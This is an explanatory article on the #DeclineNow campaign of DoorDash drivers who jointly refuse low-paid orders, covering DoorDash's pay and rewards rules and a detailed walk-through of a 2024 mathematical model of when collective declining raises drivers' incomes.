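# "Decline Now": a model of gig workers who jointly decline low-paid orders

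## The #DeclineNow campaign and DoorDash's rules on pay and refusals

#DeclineNow is a campaign by drivers for DoorDash, the largest food delivery company in the United States, to refuse low-paid orders together. It rests on a pattern that drivers noticed. Suppose DoorDash offers a driver $4.00 for a delivery and the driver declines. DoorDash then offers the same order to another driver nearby for slightly more, about $0.25 according to posts on drivers' forums. If the second driver declines as well, a third sees $4.50. The first driver gains nothing from this. But if enough drivers in a town refuse everything below an agreed amount, each of them will sometimes receive an order that the others have already pushed up.

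In *Decline Now*, Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) modelled this tactic mathematically to work out when declining together raises drivers' incomes and which drivers get the extra money. Dorothee Sigg is a doctoral researcher and Moritz Hardt a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany. Celestine Mendler-Dünner works there and at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. They posted the paper in October 2024 and published it in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. For their research, they spent a good deal of time in the campaign's Facebook groups.

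### The campaign and its critics

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, two drivers in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, started the campaign. Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021) traces their partnership to 2015, when they met in an airport parking lot while waiting for Uber passengers. After Uber's rates fell, they moved between platforms and began hosting get-togethers where gig workers compared notes. They saw that when a driver refused an order, DoorDash offered it to someone else for more money. As independent contractors, they were free to refuse orders, and by their account a few refusals were enough to make a difference in a market as small as theirs.

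In October 2019 they opened the #DeclineNow group on Facebook and urged its members to refuse any delivery that paid less than $7. The lowest pay at the time of Bloomberg's article was $3. Each refusal raises the pay by $0.25, so a $3 order has to be refused sixteen times to reach $7, which is why the tactic needs a group.

The $7 figure was meant as a wage floor that would cover a driver's costs. DoorDash drivers pay for their own fuel and repairs, and Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reports that the campaign used the US tax authority's standard deduction of 57.5 cents a mile. At that rate, a $7 order leaves the driver $5.85 after two miles but only $1.25 after ten, so the group encouraged members to ask for more on longer trips. A 2020 report by the labour group Working Washington, which Sigg and colleagues use for their model, found that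 nearly a third of DoorDash orders lost drivers money after basic expenses.

The group's moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 minimum, and called a suspension "a trip to the dungeon". One former moderator, Josie Lindström, told Bloomberg News she had suspended hundreds of people. "It has to be all of us, or it doesn't work," Lindström said, but she later quit over what she called a toxic atmosphere. Levy was refusing about 99% of offers.

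Other drivers objected to the campaign's national minimum and to its members' behavior. Amy Lee, a driver near Dallas who runs a site about gig work, argued that a single national minimum makes little sense because fuel costs, living costs and the supply of orders vary from place to place. Lee also accused members of stating things as fact without evidence and humiliating anyone who disagreed. According to WCCB Charlotte's *2 DoorDash Drivers Try To Game Company Algorithm To Drive Up Rates*, one Reddit user complained that the campaign was spoiling things for drivers who already knew how to choose orders, and that DoorDash was hiding more tips.

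The complaint about tips concerns a change in what drivers saw before accepting an order. In November 2019 DoorDash told drivers that its offer screen would show only a guaranteed minimum, and that they would see the full total after the delivery. DoorDash said this was fairer because more drivers would get a chance at valuable orders. Drivers saw it as an attack on selective declining. Some #DeclineNow members got around the change by running an old Android version of the app that still showed the full amount, so in practice the campaign combined joint refusal with better information about which orders to take.

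### A kind of algorithmic collective action

Sigg and colleagues classify #DeclineNow as algorithmic collective action, which is coordinated behaviour by a platform's users or workers that exploits how its algorithm works. They argue that an ordinary strike suits gig work badly because a driver who keeps working while the others stay home can earn unusually well. #DeclineNow members instead keep working and decline only low-paid orders.

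The tactic still has a version of the same weakness. Free riding, or benefiting from a shared good without contributing to it, takes no effort here. A driver who accepts every offer will receive some orders that pay more because other drivers refused them, and will never sit idle waiting for $7. Lindström's insistence on "all of us" makes sense given this problem.

To show that #DeclineNow is not an oddity, the three researchers collected 30 cases from forums, Facebook groups, Reddit, newspapers and academic papers. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Living artefact of collective action cases* invites others to add to the collection. The paper distinguishes three levers:

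- Sharing information: Uber drivers tell each other in a group chat whether a "surge" area, where fares are supposedly higher, really pays.
- Tampering with training data, the material from which a learning algorithm derives its rules: fan fiction writers published irreverent stories to confuse the services that collect text for AI systems.
- Acting together on an algorithm already in use: Uber drivers log out at the same moment, create an artificial shortage, and log back in when the fare has jumped.

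#DeclineNow belongs with the Uber log-outs. It needs no influence over training data, so it could work even against a pricing rule that never learns anything. The archive is good evidence that people attempt such things in many settings. It is weaker evidence that they succeed, since the researchers gathered whatever cases had left a public trace, and one of the 30, a scheme to confuse facial recognition, had so far existed only in theory.

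### What DoorDash says about pay

The campaign's idea about the algorithm was an outsiders' guess, and DoorDash's own account is brief. Base pay is the company's contribution before tips and promotions. According to DoorDash's *How Is Your Dasher Paid?* ("Dasher" is the company's word for a driver), it ranges from $2 to $10 or more per offer. It depends on estimated time, distance and "desirability", and offers that are less popular with Dashers pay more. DoorDash (2026) has since insisted that only these three factors determine base pay, and that a customer's tip never changes it.

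DoorDash pays more for unpopular orders, which fits the campaign's hypothesis, since an order that five drivers have refused is plainly unpopular. This does not confirm that each refusal raises pay by a fixed amount, because DoorDash does not explain how it measures desirability. The company might predict from past refusals that a certain kind of trip will be unpopular and price it higher from the first offer. Refusing would then raise pay on later orders of that kind but not on the refused order. Or the price might rise with waiting time. The grocery delivery company Instacart similarly adds a "Pay Boost" to an order that nobody has accepted for a while, according to *Pricing with Tips in Three-Sided Delivery Platforms* (2025). Refusals take time, so a driver who sees a higher price on a refused order cannot easily tell whether the refusals or the wait raised it.

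Ma, Ma and Romero (2026), in *Sequential Offering in On-Demand Platforms*, explain why a platform has reason to raise its offer after a refusal. They describe such increases as widespread and name DoorDash, but their source for DoorDash is the company itself, so this is hardly independent confirmation. In their model, a platform offers a job to one worker after another and tries to maximize the total benefit to platform and workers. While many suitable workers remain, a refusal matters little and the platform can start low. Each refusal uses up a candidate, so the expected value of continuing falls, and the best total wage for the next offer rises or at least stays level. Nothing in the model makes the increases equal, so a constant $0.25 is at best a convenient simplification.

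KQED's *Why Some DoorDash Drivers Are on Strike*, about a strike in July 2021, gives the pay range as $2 to $10 or more, and drivers said the lower end had previously been $3. Refusals had evidently not kept the opening offers from falling, but this does not show that the campaign failed, since nobody knows what DoorDash would have paid without it.

Declining offers cannot raise base pay in DoorDash's *Earn by Time mode*, which drivers can choose in some cities. The mode pays a guaranteed hourly rate for active time, from accepting an offer to completing it, so base pay does not depend on the individual offer. In DoorDash's example of $14 an hour, a 30-minute delivery earns $7 in base pay and an 8-minute delivery earns $1.87, plus tips. Drivers earn nothing while waiting between orders. The mode also limits drivers to one refusal an hour, according to a guide DoorDash published for them in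 May 2024 (DoorDash, 2024). A second refusal within the hour ends the session, after which the driver can go back to earning per offer. Drivers in this mode accept nearly every offer. If DoorDash can pass them an order that #DeclineNow members have refused, they have the same effect on the campaign as free riders, whether or not they support it.

### What refusing costs a driver

DoorDash has always said that drivers may refuse orders. It repeated this to Bloomberg News in 2021, adding that coordinated declining slows deliveries. But it rewards drivers who accept orders. In 2021 it did this through "Top Dasher" status, which required a driver to accept 70% of offers. According to Vice, the status let drivers work when the app was limiting the number of drivers, and gave them priority for new orders. Levy, who accepted about 1% of offers, fell far short of the requirement.

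DoorDash's current rules, set out in *Dasher Ratings Explained*, require drivers to have a customer rating of at least 4.2 out of 5 and complete at least 90% of the orders they accept, but set no minimum acceptance rate. The acceptance rate still counts towards rewards. It covers the last 100 offers, so a refusal stays on a driver's record until 100 more have come in. The earlier *Dasher Rewards Program* had separate minimums for acceptance, completion and customer rating, which varied by area. In December 2024 DoorDash began to test a combined score, and its *How Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More Flexible* (2024) lists the points. DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating* describes the version that applied in most US areas in November 2026, and its *New York City Dasher Rewards Program* has stricter terms.

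| Scheme | What the acceptance rate counts for | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Top Dasher, 2021 | 70% required | 95% completion, among others |
| Pilot score, December 2024 | Up to 25 of 100 points; Silver from 60, Gold from 65, Platinum from 75 | Completion up to 35 points, punctuality 30, customer rating 10 |
| Most US areas, November 2026 | One of six factors; drivers see their points in the app | Completion, customer rating, punctuality, order quality, orders in the last 30 days |
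| New York City | 65% for Silver, 85% for Gold and Platinum | Completion 95%, 95% and 97%; punctuality 75%, 80% and 85%; 200 deliveries in 30 days for Platinum |

The pilot penalized selective drivers fairly lightly. A driver with no points for acceptance could still reach Platinum, but only with full marks on everything else (35 + 30 + 10 = 75). The rules are stricter in New York, where a driver who refuses more than 15 of the last 100 offers loses Gold and Platinum status and the weekly bonus that comes with it.

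Drivers in DoorDash's Silver, Gold and Platinum tiers get priority for high-paying orders, which DoorDash defines by total pay, including tips. In most US areas they also get priority on offers in general, with Platinum first. #DeclineNow members are waiting for high-paying orders, but a low acceptance rate can give them lower priority for those orders.

DoorDash may also penalize refusals more directly. Doug H, a driver, reports in *DoorDash can pause or end your Dash for low acceptance rates*, a blog post updated in June 2026, that in some cities the app pauses a driver's shift for five minutes after several refusals in a row. After three such pauses, it may end the shift, and the driver then loses any remaining scheduled hours. His evidence is drivers' screenshots, and the penalty does not appear in DoorDash's rules on ratings.

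The other threat to the campaign comes from drivers who have never heard of it. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, told Bloomberg News that shaming may have contributed to any success #DeclineNow has had, because people rarely stick to such actions unless defecting has consequences. But she said the company keeps attracting new drivers with bonuses, and that these drivers, who do not know what to do, are "like the scabs". In her experience, drivers who try to influence an algorithm always end up disappointed. TUC (2026), the British trade union federation, says a deliberate oversupply of labour on UK platforms lets companies offer very low pay.

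Membership figures lend some support to Dubal's point. The Facebook group had 40,000 members in April 2021, and DoorDash reported more than 6 million drivers for 2022. Even if every member declined low-paid orders, they would have made up well under 1% of drivers. Orders circulate locally, so the share in a place like the Lehigh Valley could have been far higher, but a few dozen recruits could easily dilute a local majority. Oversupply is also decisive in the researchers' model.

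### Does declining work?

Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure the campaign's effect. The best-known figures come from a drivers' Facebook page, which compared drivers who accepted every order with drivers who declined selectively. Lee published the comparison, and Vice reported it. Each group's figures covered a little over nine hours of work. The selective drivers grossed $21.15 an hour and $1.26 a mile, compared with $12.41 an hour and $0.68 a mile for those who accepted everything.

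The gap is wider after driving costs. The figures imply that both groups drove roughly the same distance each hour, about 17 miles for the selective drivers and 18 for the others. If each mile costs 57.5 cents, as the campaign assumed, the selective drivers kept about $11.50 an hour and the others less than $2.

Sigg and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that the #DeclineNow strategy works, but it supports only the narrower claim that a driver can earn more by being selective. Offers vary in tips and distance, so a driver who skips the bad ones will earn more per mile even if DoorDash never raises the price of a refused order. Joint refusal is supposed to raise base pay on the orders that other drivers have turned down. If it did, drivers who accept everything would share in the increase, and the gap between the two groups might shrink. Detecting this effect would require recording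 base pay separately from tips, in the same area, with and without a large group of decliners. The comparison covers nine hours of gross earnings, so it cannot detect the effect, and Vice does not report how many drivers took part or how they were assigned. DoorDash says that Dashers who accept more offers typically earn more over a shift, but it gives no figures, and its own priority system would help to make that true.

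An observation from another company, Deliveroo, bears directly on whether refusing an order raises its pay. James Farrar, founder of the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, wrote in 2023 about a delivery job that couriers had refused for 90 minutes, during which the offer rose 52%, from £6.04 to £9.20. This is a single order, and Farrar did not give the number of refusals, so the increase could have depended on the refusals or on the time that passed.

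## How the model follows an order from driver to driver

In Sigg and colleagues' model, only refusals raise the pay on an order. Each of the N drivers is either idle or out on a delivery. One new order comes in at every time step. The platform picks an idle driver at random and offers the order at a starting pay of r. If the driver refuses, the platform raises the pay by a fixed amount δ and picks again at random from all the idle drivers, so it may offer the order to the same driver again immediately. This continues until a driver accepts. That driver is then busy for b time steps before returning to the idle pool. All the refusals of an order happen within one time step, so the idle pool doesn't change while the order is being offered.

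The model has two kinds of driver. Participants have agreed on a threshold τ and decline every offer below it, while non-participants accept any offer. The participation share α is the fraction of all drivers who are participants. Drivers never switch groups or adapt to what others do, so chance alone determines who gets which order and at what pay.

### Who gets the order

The simulations use the campaign's threshold of $7, a starting pay of $4 and an increase of $0.25 per refusal. The number of refusals that an order needs to reach the threshold is therefore

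Z = (τ − r)/δ = (7 − 4)/0.25 = 12

Let q be the participants' share of the idle drivers, so each pick is a participant with probability q. A participant gets the order only if the first 13 picks are all participants, because twelve must refuse it before the thirteenth can accept it at $7. This happens with probability q^(Z+1), here q^13. Otherwise, the first non-participant picked takes the order at whatever pay it has reached.

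A non-participant who comes first in the chain gets $4, and one who comes after three refusals gets $4.75. The spillover is the average of these increases over all the orders that non-participants accept. The probability that exactly z participants refuse before a non-participant accepts is q^z(1 − q), and the increase is then zδ. To get the average, Sigg and colleagues add up the cases from z = 0 to z = Z and divide by the probability that a non-participant gets the order at all:

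spillover = δ × [sum of z × q^z × (1 − q)] / (1 − q^(Z+1))

This simplifies to

spillover = δq × (Zq^(Z+1) − (Z + 1)q^Z + 1) / ((1 − q)(1 − q^(Z+1)))

The figures below are calculations from the paper's formulas, using the simulation values.

| Participants' share of idle drivers (q) | Chance that a participant gets the order | Average spillover to a non-participant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | $0.25 |
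| 0.75 | 2.4% | $0.67 |
| 0.9 | 25% | $1.14 |
| 0.95 | 51% | $1.32 |

When half of the idle drivers are participants, about one order in 8,000 goes to a participant. Participants get half of the orders only when they make up nearly 95% of the idle drivers.

When there are too many drivers, q is usually higher than α, so a campaign that has recruited half of the drivers has better prospects than this suggests. Non-participants take most of the orders, so they are busy more of the time and most idle drivers are participants. With 60 drivers, half of them participants, and enough orders to keep 30 drivers busy, a rough calculation that ignores random fluctuations puts q at about 0.86 and the participants' share of orders at about 14%.

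### From orders to hourly income

Income in the model means expected hourly pay after driving costs. An order costs the driver cm, the cost per mile (c) times the number of miles (m). If participants together deliver D orders an hour and non-participants deliver A, the average incomes are:

participant's income = D × (τ − cm) / (αN)

non-participant's income = A × (r + average spillover − cm) / ((1 − α)N)

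Participants earn exactly τ on each order they deliver, so their income depends on how many orders they get. Non-participants earn less per order but usually deliver more of them.

One order arrives in each time step and a delivery takes b steps, so b drivers are just enough to serve every order. Sigg and colleagues call it undersupply when the number of drivers, N, is at most b, and oversupply when N is larger. The degree of oversupply is N/b, so it is 2 when there are 60 drivers and 30 would be enough.

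In undersupply, drivers get a new order as soon as they finish the last one, and at most one driver is idle at any moment. If the idle driver is a participant, the order keeps coming back to them until its pay reaches $7. A non-participant takes it at $4, with no spillover. Orders that arrive while all drivers are busy go undelivered. In oversupply, every order is delivered, and the idle drivers compete for the next one.

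The same reasoning gives base utility, the income when nobody declines. With n orders an hour, it is (n/b)(r − cm) in undersupply and (n/N)(r − cm) in oversupply, where the drivers share a fixed number of orders.

Two formulas in the paper contain errors that affect anyone recomputing the results. The formula for a non-participant's income includes every order that participants do not take, even though nobody delivers some of those orders in undersupply. The appendix formula for base utility divides by the smaller of 1 and the degree of oversupply, but it should divide by the larger. The proofs use the correct quantities, so the theorems are unaffected.

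### Where the numbers come from

| Quantity | Value in the simulations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (τ) | $7 | The campaign's minimum |
| Starting pay (r) | $4 | The researchers' choice, between DoorDash's $2 minimum and the threshold |
| Increase per refusal (δ) | $0.25 | Drivers' posts on forums such as Reddit |
| Cost per mile (c) | $0.60 | The US tax authority's mileage rate, rounded |
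| Miles per order (m) | 6 | A little below Working Washington's average of 6.8 |
| Orders per hour (n) | 60 | The researchers' own estimate |
| Length of a delivery (b) | 30 time steps | Working Washington's average of 30 minutes |
| Drivers (N) | 30 to 150 | A range that gives degrees of oversupply from 1 to 5 |

With 60 orders an hour, a time step lasts one minute. Each simulation runs for 150 steps to settle and then for 10,000 recorded steps, or about a week of orders around the clock.

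Working Washington's figures come from just over 200 data points. Gizmodo noted that drivers reported their own mileage and that the sample was a very small portion of the jobs DoorDash handles in a day. Still, hardly any other data on drivers' pay are public.

The figure of 60 orders an hour is a guess at how many orders arise close enough together for DoorDash to offer them to the same drivers. Sigg and colleagues found no documentation for it. The figure matters less than it seems to. If there were only 30 orders an hour, 15 constantly busy drivers could serve them instead of 30, but each would still complete two half-hour deliveries an hour. The forum figure for δ matters more. If each refusal added $0.50, an order would need only six refusals, and at q = 0.9 a participant would get it 48% of the time instead of 25%.

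The starting pay needs the most care in interpreting the results. Driving costs come to $3.60 an order, so a driver keeps $0.40 from a $4 order and $3.40 from a $7 order, or 8.5 times as much. Because the starting profit is so small, percentage gains in the model look very large, and dollar gains are a better guide. The $0.40 also depends on the distance driven. At Working Washington's average of 6.8 miles, the driver would lose 8 cents on the same $4 order. Sigg and colleagues chose values at which the starting pay covers costs because one of their theorems requires it.

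### How the assumptions affect participants' income

Four of the model's simplifications probably make declining look more profitable for participants than it would be in practice, and a fifth, the absence of tips, probably makes it look less profitable.

**In the model, refusing an order has no drawbacks.** In reality, a refusal takes time. If each one took half a minute, twelve would delay an order by six minutes, during which non-participants would finish other deliveries and return to the pool. Refusing may also lead to worse offers. An, Garin and Kovak (2025) write in *Delivering Higher Pay?* that drivers who turn down tasks typically get fewer and less desirable ones later, although they give this as background and did not measure it. DoorDash also runs a promotion called Delivery Streaks, which pays drivers extra for accepting and completing consecutive offers (DoorDash, *How Dasher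 Pay Works*).

A loss of priority would hurt participants in two ways, because they would see fewer offers and the offers they refused would rise less. Suppose q is 0.9 but the platform picks each participant half as often as each non-participant. Each pick is then a participant with a probability of only 0.82, and the chance that a participant gets the order falls from 25% to about 7%.

**The workforce is fixed.** The model leaves out the drivers whom higher pay would probably attract, and this may be its most damaging omission. An and colleagues studied a Seattle law that set a minimum base pay for each delivery from January 2024. They used records from Gridwise, an app drivers use to track their earnings, to compare drivers who had worked mainly in Seattle with drivers elsewhere in Washington State. Average base pay per delivery doubled in Seattle. But the more active drivers completed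 fewer deliveries and waited longer between them, and after the first month they earned no more per month than they would have without the law. Newcomers took a growing share of the deliveries. An and colleagues also cite a study of Uber by Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, in which higher pay per trip brought in more drivers until hourly earnings returned to their original level.

Seattle is an imperfect comparison because platforms there added fees of about $5 to customers' orders, and demand and tips fell, whereas joint refusal does not directly raise what customers pay. Additional drivers would still enter in much the same way, even if nobody new signed up. DoorDash's *Minnesota Overview* (2023) reports that the average driver in that state spent less than three hours a week on deliveries, so existing drivers could easily work more. DoorDash itself relies on this response. *Managing Supply and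 Demand Balance Through Machine Learning* (Sajin, 2021) explains that the company generally raises pay when demand is high so that enough drivers are available. In the model, additional drivers would raise the degree of oversupply, and they would also lower α if most of them accepted every order.

**The model assumes that orders are identical and carry no tips.** On the major delivery platforms in Washington State, An and colleagues found that tips made up 52% to 62% of base pay and tips combined. With tips, participants would probably do better than in the model. An offer that shows $4 in base pay and a $2 tip needs only four refusals to reach $7, and at q = 0.9 a participant gets it 59% of the time. With a visible $3 tip, the offer reaches $7 without any refusals. Participants could fill much of their time with well-tipped orders, though part of that gain would come from their own choice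 of orders rather than from other drivers' refusals.

Differences in base pay might offset some of this advantage. According to Truthout, Working Washington found that jobs with tips under $1 paid 1.8 times as much per hour, before expenses, as jobs with tips over $8. The comparison apparently excludes tips. DoorDash says that base pay never depends on the tip, but both claims could be true. If drivers refuse poorly tipped orders more often, and unpopular orders pay more, poorly tipped orders will have higher base pay even though DoorDash ignores the tip. That would fit the campaign's theory, but the sample is too small to confirm or rule it out.

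**In the model, the platform raises pay until someone accepts.** A real company has a limit on what it will pay. In another model, by Ma and colleagues, the best offer to each worker equals the value of the job minus the expected value of continuing with the remaining workers, so it can never exceed the value of the job. If DoorDash stopped raising pay at $6, participants would get none of the $4 orders in the simulations, however many drivers joined them. Non-participants would still get a spillover.

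Ma and colleagues also show that, under a broad range of conditions, the platform does best by first approaching the most suitable worker, such as the closest. In Sigg and colleagues' model, the platform picks drivers at random, and every driver has the same costs. If DoorDash started with the closest driver, the raised offers would tend to reach drivers further away. Three extra miles would cost a participant $1.80 of the $3.40 they would otherwise keep from a $7 order.

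**In the model, the platform never changes its rule.** DoorDash, however, adjusted its pay in the year the campaign began. In August 2019, 5% of deliveries earned drivers less than $3, and by the end of October the company had cut this to 4% by raising pay on single low-paid jobs (Fortune, 2019). Higher starting pay would help participants and everyone else. At q = 0.9, a participant would get 39% of orders that started at $5. But a company that was losing money to joint refusals would have a reason to start lower, and a participant would get only 11% of orders that started at $2.

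DoorDash could also offer each order to several drivers at once. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* simulates this for trip requests, using data from the ride-hailing company Lyft. In the simulations, it consistently improved measures of how well the platform fulfilled requests, so a platform might adopt it even if drivers weren't jointly declining orders. It would badly weaken joint refusal, because a single non-participant among the recipients could take the order before its pay rose. At q = 0.9, pay reaches $7 on about 28% of orders when the platform asks one driver at a time, but it would reach $7 on only about 0.2% if five randomly chosen drivers saw each offer.

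## When declining raises earnings, and for whom

In the model, joint refusal always raises drivers' average income, but the extra money does not always reach the drivers who refuse. Sigg and colleagues use three measures to work out who gains, all in dollars per hour:

- The gain of collective action (G) is the average income of all drivers under the strategy minus base utility, the income when nobody declines.
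- The benefit of freeriding (F) is a non-participant's income under the strategy minus base utility.
- The benefit of participation (B) is a participant's income minus a non-participant's, both under the strategy.

A participant's gain over base utility is F + B, so participants may be better off than they would be without a campaign even when B is negative.

### Why average income rises

Sigg and colleagues prove that G is positive however many drivers there are and however few of them participate. In oversupply, drivers deliver every order with or without the campaign, and their driving costs stay the same. Only the pay changes. The D orders an hour that participants deliver pay τ instead of r, and the A orders that non-participants deliver pay r plus the spillover:

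G = [D × (τ − r) + A × average spillover] / N

Neither term can be negative, and the spillover is positive whenever both kinds of driver are present. In undersupply there is no spillover, and G is α(n/b)(τ − r). With the paper's values, G is $6α an hour, or $3 an hour if half of the drivers participate.

The theorem follows almost directly from the model's assumptions that a refusal never loses an order or lowers its pay. It has little bearing on a platform where customers cancel orders that take too long.

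The average can also rise while participants lose. Suppose 6 of 60 drivers participate. About 30 drivers are idle at any time, and the platform almost never picks participants 13 times in a row, so the six earn practically nothing, compared with base utility of $0.40. The other 54 drivers earn about $0.51. They gain about 6 cents an order from the refusals and also deliver the orders that the participants gave up.

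This example and the other dollar figures for oversupply are approximate calculations from the model's formulas. Sigg and colleagues present their own simulation results as charts.

### Undersupply: participants keep the whole gain

When there are no more drivers than the orders can keep busy, every driver completes n/b orders an hour, or two with the paper's values. A participant earns 2 × ($7 − $3.60) = $6.80 an hour and a non-participant 2 × ($4 − $3.60) = $0.80. Driving costs cancel out of the difference:

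B = (n/b)(τ − cm) − (n/b)(r − cm) = (n/b)(τ − r) = $6

Non-participants earn the same as they would without a campaign, so F is zero. Neither result depends on the size of the group. Even a single participant would earn $6.80, which is odd if the tactic needs a group.

This happens because the platform has no other driver available, so it keeps offering the order to the same one. But in the campaign's account, DoorDash offers a refused order to another driver nearby. The results change a great deal if the platform never offers a driver the same order twice and leaves an order undelivered once every idle driver has refused it.

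With 30 drivers, half of them participants, a participant who is alone in the idle pool now refuses at $4 and gets nothing. Idle participants accumulate until there are 12. When another participant returns from a delivery, 12 drivers can refuse the next order and the thirteenth can take it at $7. So 12 of the 15 participants are always idle, the group delivers only six orders an hour, and each participant earns $1.36 an hour. Non-participants still deliver two orders an hour each. On average, six participants refuse an order before a non-participant receives it, so it pays $5.50, and non-participants earn $3.80 an hour.

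Under this rule, participants earn $2.44 less than non-participants instead of $6 more. Average income is still above base utility, but drivers deliver only 36 orders an hour instead of 60. If a market had 12 or fewer drivers and all of them participated, nobody would deliver anything and G would be negative. The claim that undersupply rules out free riding therefore depends on a detail of DoorDash's system that the researchers had to assume.

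### Oversupply: when participation still pays

With more drivers than the orders require, participants can be sure of work only if non-participants are too few to serve all the demand. A delivery lasts b time steps, so each non-participant can take at most one of every b orders. Together they can take at most (1 − α)N. If that number is below b, the rest must go to participants, whose share of orders is at least

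1 − (1 − α)N/b

With 60 drivers and 90% participation, the six non-participants can take at most 6 of every 30 orders, which leaves at least 80% for participants. With 30 or more non-participants, the guaranteed share is zero and participants depend on lucky picks.

Sigg and colleagues put this minimum share into the formula for B and solve for the degree of oversupply. Their theorem, in simplified form, states that if the starting pay covers driving costs, participation pays whenever

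N/b < [P − αR/(1 − α)] / [(1 − α)P + αS]

Here P is a driver's profit on an order at the threshold ($3.40), S is the profit at the starting pay ($0.40), and R is the spillover averaged over all orders, counting the spillover as zero for orders that participants deliver. The proof shows only that this condition is sufficient, although the paper's wording suggests that it is necessary. Participants usually get more than their guaranteed minimum, so participating can raise their earnings even where the condition fails. In the simulations, the theorem's boundary is fairly close to the actual one.

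The condition is also harder to apply than it looks, because R depends on the number of drivers and has to be simulated or approximated. At 90% participation and 40 drivers, the condition holds, since the right-hand side is about 2.9 and the degree of oversupply is 1.3. With 60 drivers, R is larger and the right-hand side falls to about 1.6, while the degree of oversupply is 2. The condition then fails, and participants do earn slightly less than non-participants.

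| Drivers | Participants | Participant's hourly income | Non-participant's hourly income | Base utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | $4.9 | $3.0 | $0.60 |
| 60 | 54 | $3.1 | $3.2 | $0.40 |
| 60 | 30 | $0.9 | $2.3 | $0.40 |
| 50 | 49 | $4.0 | $3.3 | $0.48 |
| 150 | 149 | $1.3 | $2.9 | $0.16 |

The last two rows of the table describe a single driver who accepts every order while all the others decline low-paid ones. With 50 drivers, 21 are idle when an order comes in, and the lone accepter has a 47% chance of getting it. This driver waits about a minute between deliveries and completes 1.9 an hour, at an average of $5.33 each. The decliners complete only about 1.2 an hour each, but they earn more per hour because their deliveries pay more.

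With 150 drivers, the last accepter waits about nine minutes between deliveries but still completes 1.5 deliveries an hour, about four times as many as each decliner. Both groups earn far more than base utility, but declining no longer benefits the individual driver. If the last accepter joined the campaign, that driver's income would fall from about $2.90 to $1.36. With 50 drivers, joining would raise it from about $3.30 to $4.08.

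With these parameter values, once there are more than about 60 drivers (a degree of oversupply of 2), any single member of a unanimous campaign would earn more by leaving it. If they all left, however, they would return to base utility. Above that threshold, a campaign needs loyalty or social pressure to survive, which may help explain #DeclineNow's harsh treatment of dissenters.

Real markets may well be beyond that point. Sigg and colleagues cite ride-hailing data from a large Asian city, where 200 to 650 drivers competed for fewer than 75 jobs. If those numbers are comparable to the model's, the degree of oversupply was at least 2.7.

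### What the simulations add

Sigg and colleagues varied the participation share from 0 to 1 and the number of drivers from 30 to 150. When the group of participants is large, G shrinks as oversupply grows, because more drivers share the same orders. Free riders gain most when the group is large and oversupply is low but above zero. The strategy also works best overall under these conditions. Participants do better than free riders only if the group is large and oversupply is low.

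For small groups of participants, the average gain is larger in slight oversupply than in undersupply. Suppose 3 of 33 drivers participate. The idle pool is usually just the three participants and one non-participant, so most orders are declined a few times before the non-participant takes them. The average gain is nearly $1 an hour, compared with about $0.55 for the same participation share in undersupply. But most of the gain goes to non-participants, who gain about $1 each, while participants gain only about $0.20.

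The researchers also modeled competition among only nearby drivers by having the platform choose a driver for each order from k idle drivers drawn at random. With k = 10 and half of all drivers participating, participants earned slightly more than in the main model and non-participants slightly less. When k was smaller, participants needed a smaller group to do better than non-participants.

Small draws help participants because some include only participants. If 90% of idle drivers are participants, about 35% of draws of ten include only participants, and a participant is then certain to get the order at $7. Counting mixed draws too, participants get about 46% of orders, compared with 25% when all idle drivers compete.

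Sigg and colleagues take the test as a sign that the main model, if anything, understates participants' income. That conclusion again requires the platform to offer an order to the same driver repeatedly. If ten drivers each see an order only once, they can refuse it only ten times, and the tenth driver is offered $6.25, so participants holding out for $7 would get no orders.

### Working in shifts

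Oversupply weakens the strategy, so Sigg and colleagues propose that participants reduce it by dividing the day into up to four six-hour shifts and each working one. But this leaves fewer participants to decline orders at any one time, while non-participants, in the model, are active in every shift.

If 80 of 100 drivers participate, two shifts leave 40 participants and 20 non-participants active at a time, and four shifts leave 20 of each.

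| Shifts | Active drivers | Participants among them | Participant's hourly income | Non-participant's hourly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80% | $1.2 | $2.7 |
| 2 | 60 | 67% | $2.0 | $2.9 |
| 4 | 40 | 50% | $3.6 | $2.8 |

In this example, four shifts triple participants' hourly income and make participation worthwhile, even though participants are now only half of the active drivers. In simulations with 50 drivers, the largest number of shifts also gave participants the highest income once their group exceeded a certain size. With 100 or 150 drivers, the group had to be larger, because a small one could not reduce oversupply enough.

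Shifts can eliminate oversupply. If 40 of 50 drivers participate and split into two shifts, only 30 drivers are active at a time, and participants' income rises from about $3.50 to $6.80. Non-participants' income falls from about $3.20 to $0.80 because spillover ends. Four shifts would not raise hourly income further and would leave a third of the orders undelivered.

Part of the benefit comes from the shifts themselves, because fewer drivers share the orders in each one. If the 80 drivers in the first example worked in four shifts and accepted every order, hourly income would still rise from $0.24 to $0.60. Sigg and colleagues do not separate this effect from the effect of refusals. They acknowledge that shifts need much more coordination and suggest building apps to help. A driver can decline a $4 order alone, but a shift system requires everyone to agree on who works when.

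A harder problem is that the model assumes the same demand in every shift. DoorDash's *Dash Report 2025* (2025) reports that 5 pm to 9 pm was the busiest time of day in 2024. *Deciphering Delivery Mobility* (2025), which analyses 28 days of delivery riders' movements, finds that orders and riders' availability both peak at lunch and dinner. Someone would have to work the quiet shifts. If orders fell to 30 an hour in one of the four shifts, 15 drivers could serve them all, and the 20 non-participants would take nearly every order. Participants on that shift would earn less than $0.20 an hour, below the $0.30 they would earn if nobody declined. The group could rotate the quiet shifts or schedule more members at dinner time, but the second option would bring back some of the oversupply.

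Other drivers may also take participants' places. An and colleagues found that drivers who started after Seattle's minimum-pay law took effect were doing most of the deliveries within three months. Existing drivers can have a similar effect by working longer. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) found in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* that drivers did so after Uber raised fares, and that the gain in hourly earnings had largely disappeared after about two months.

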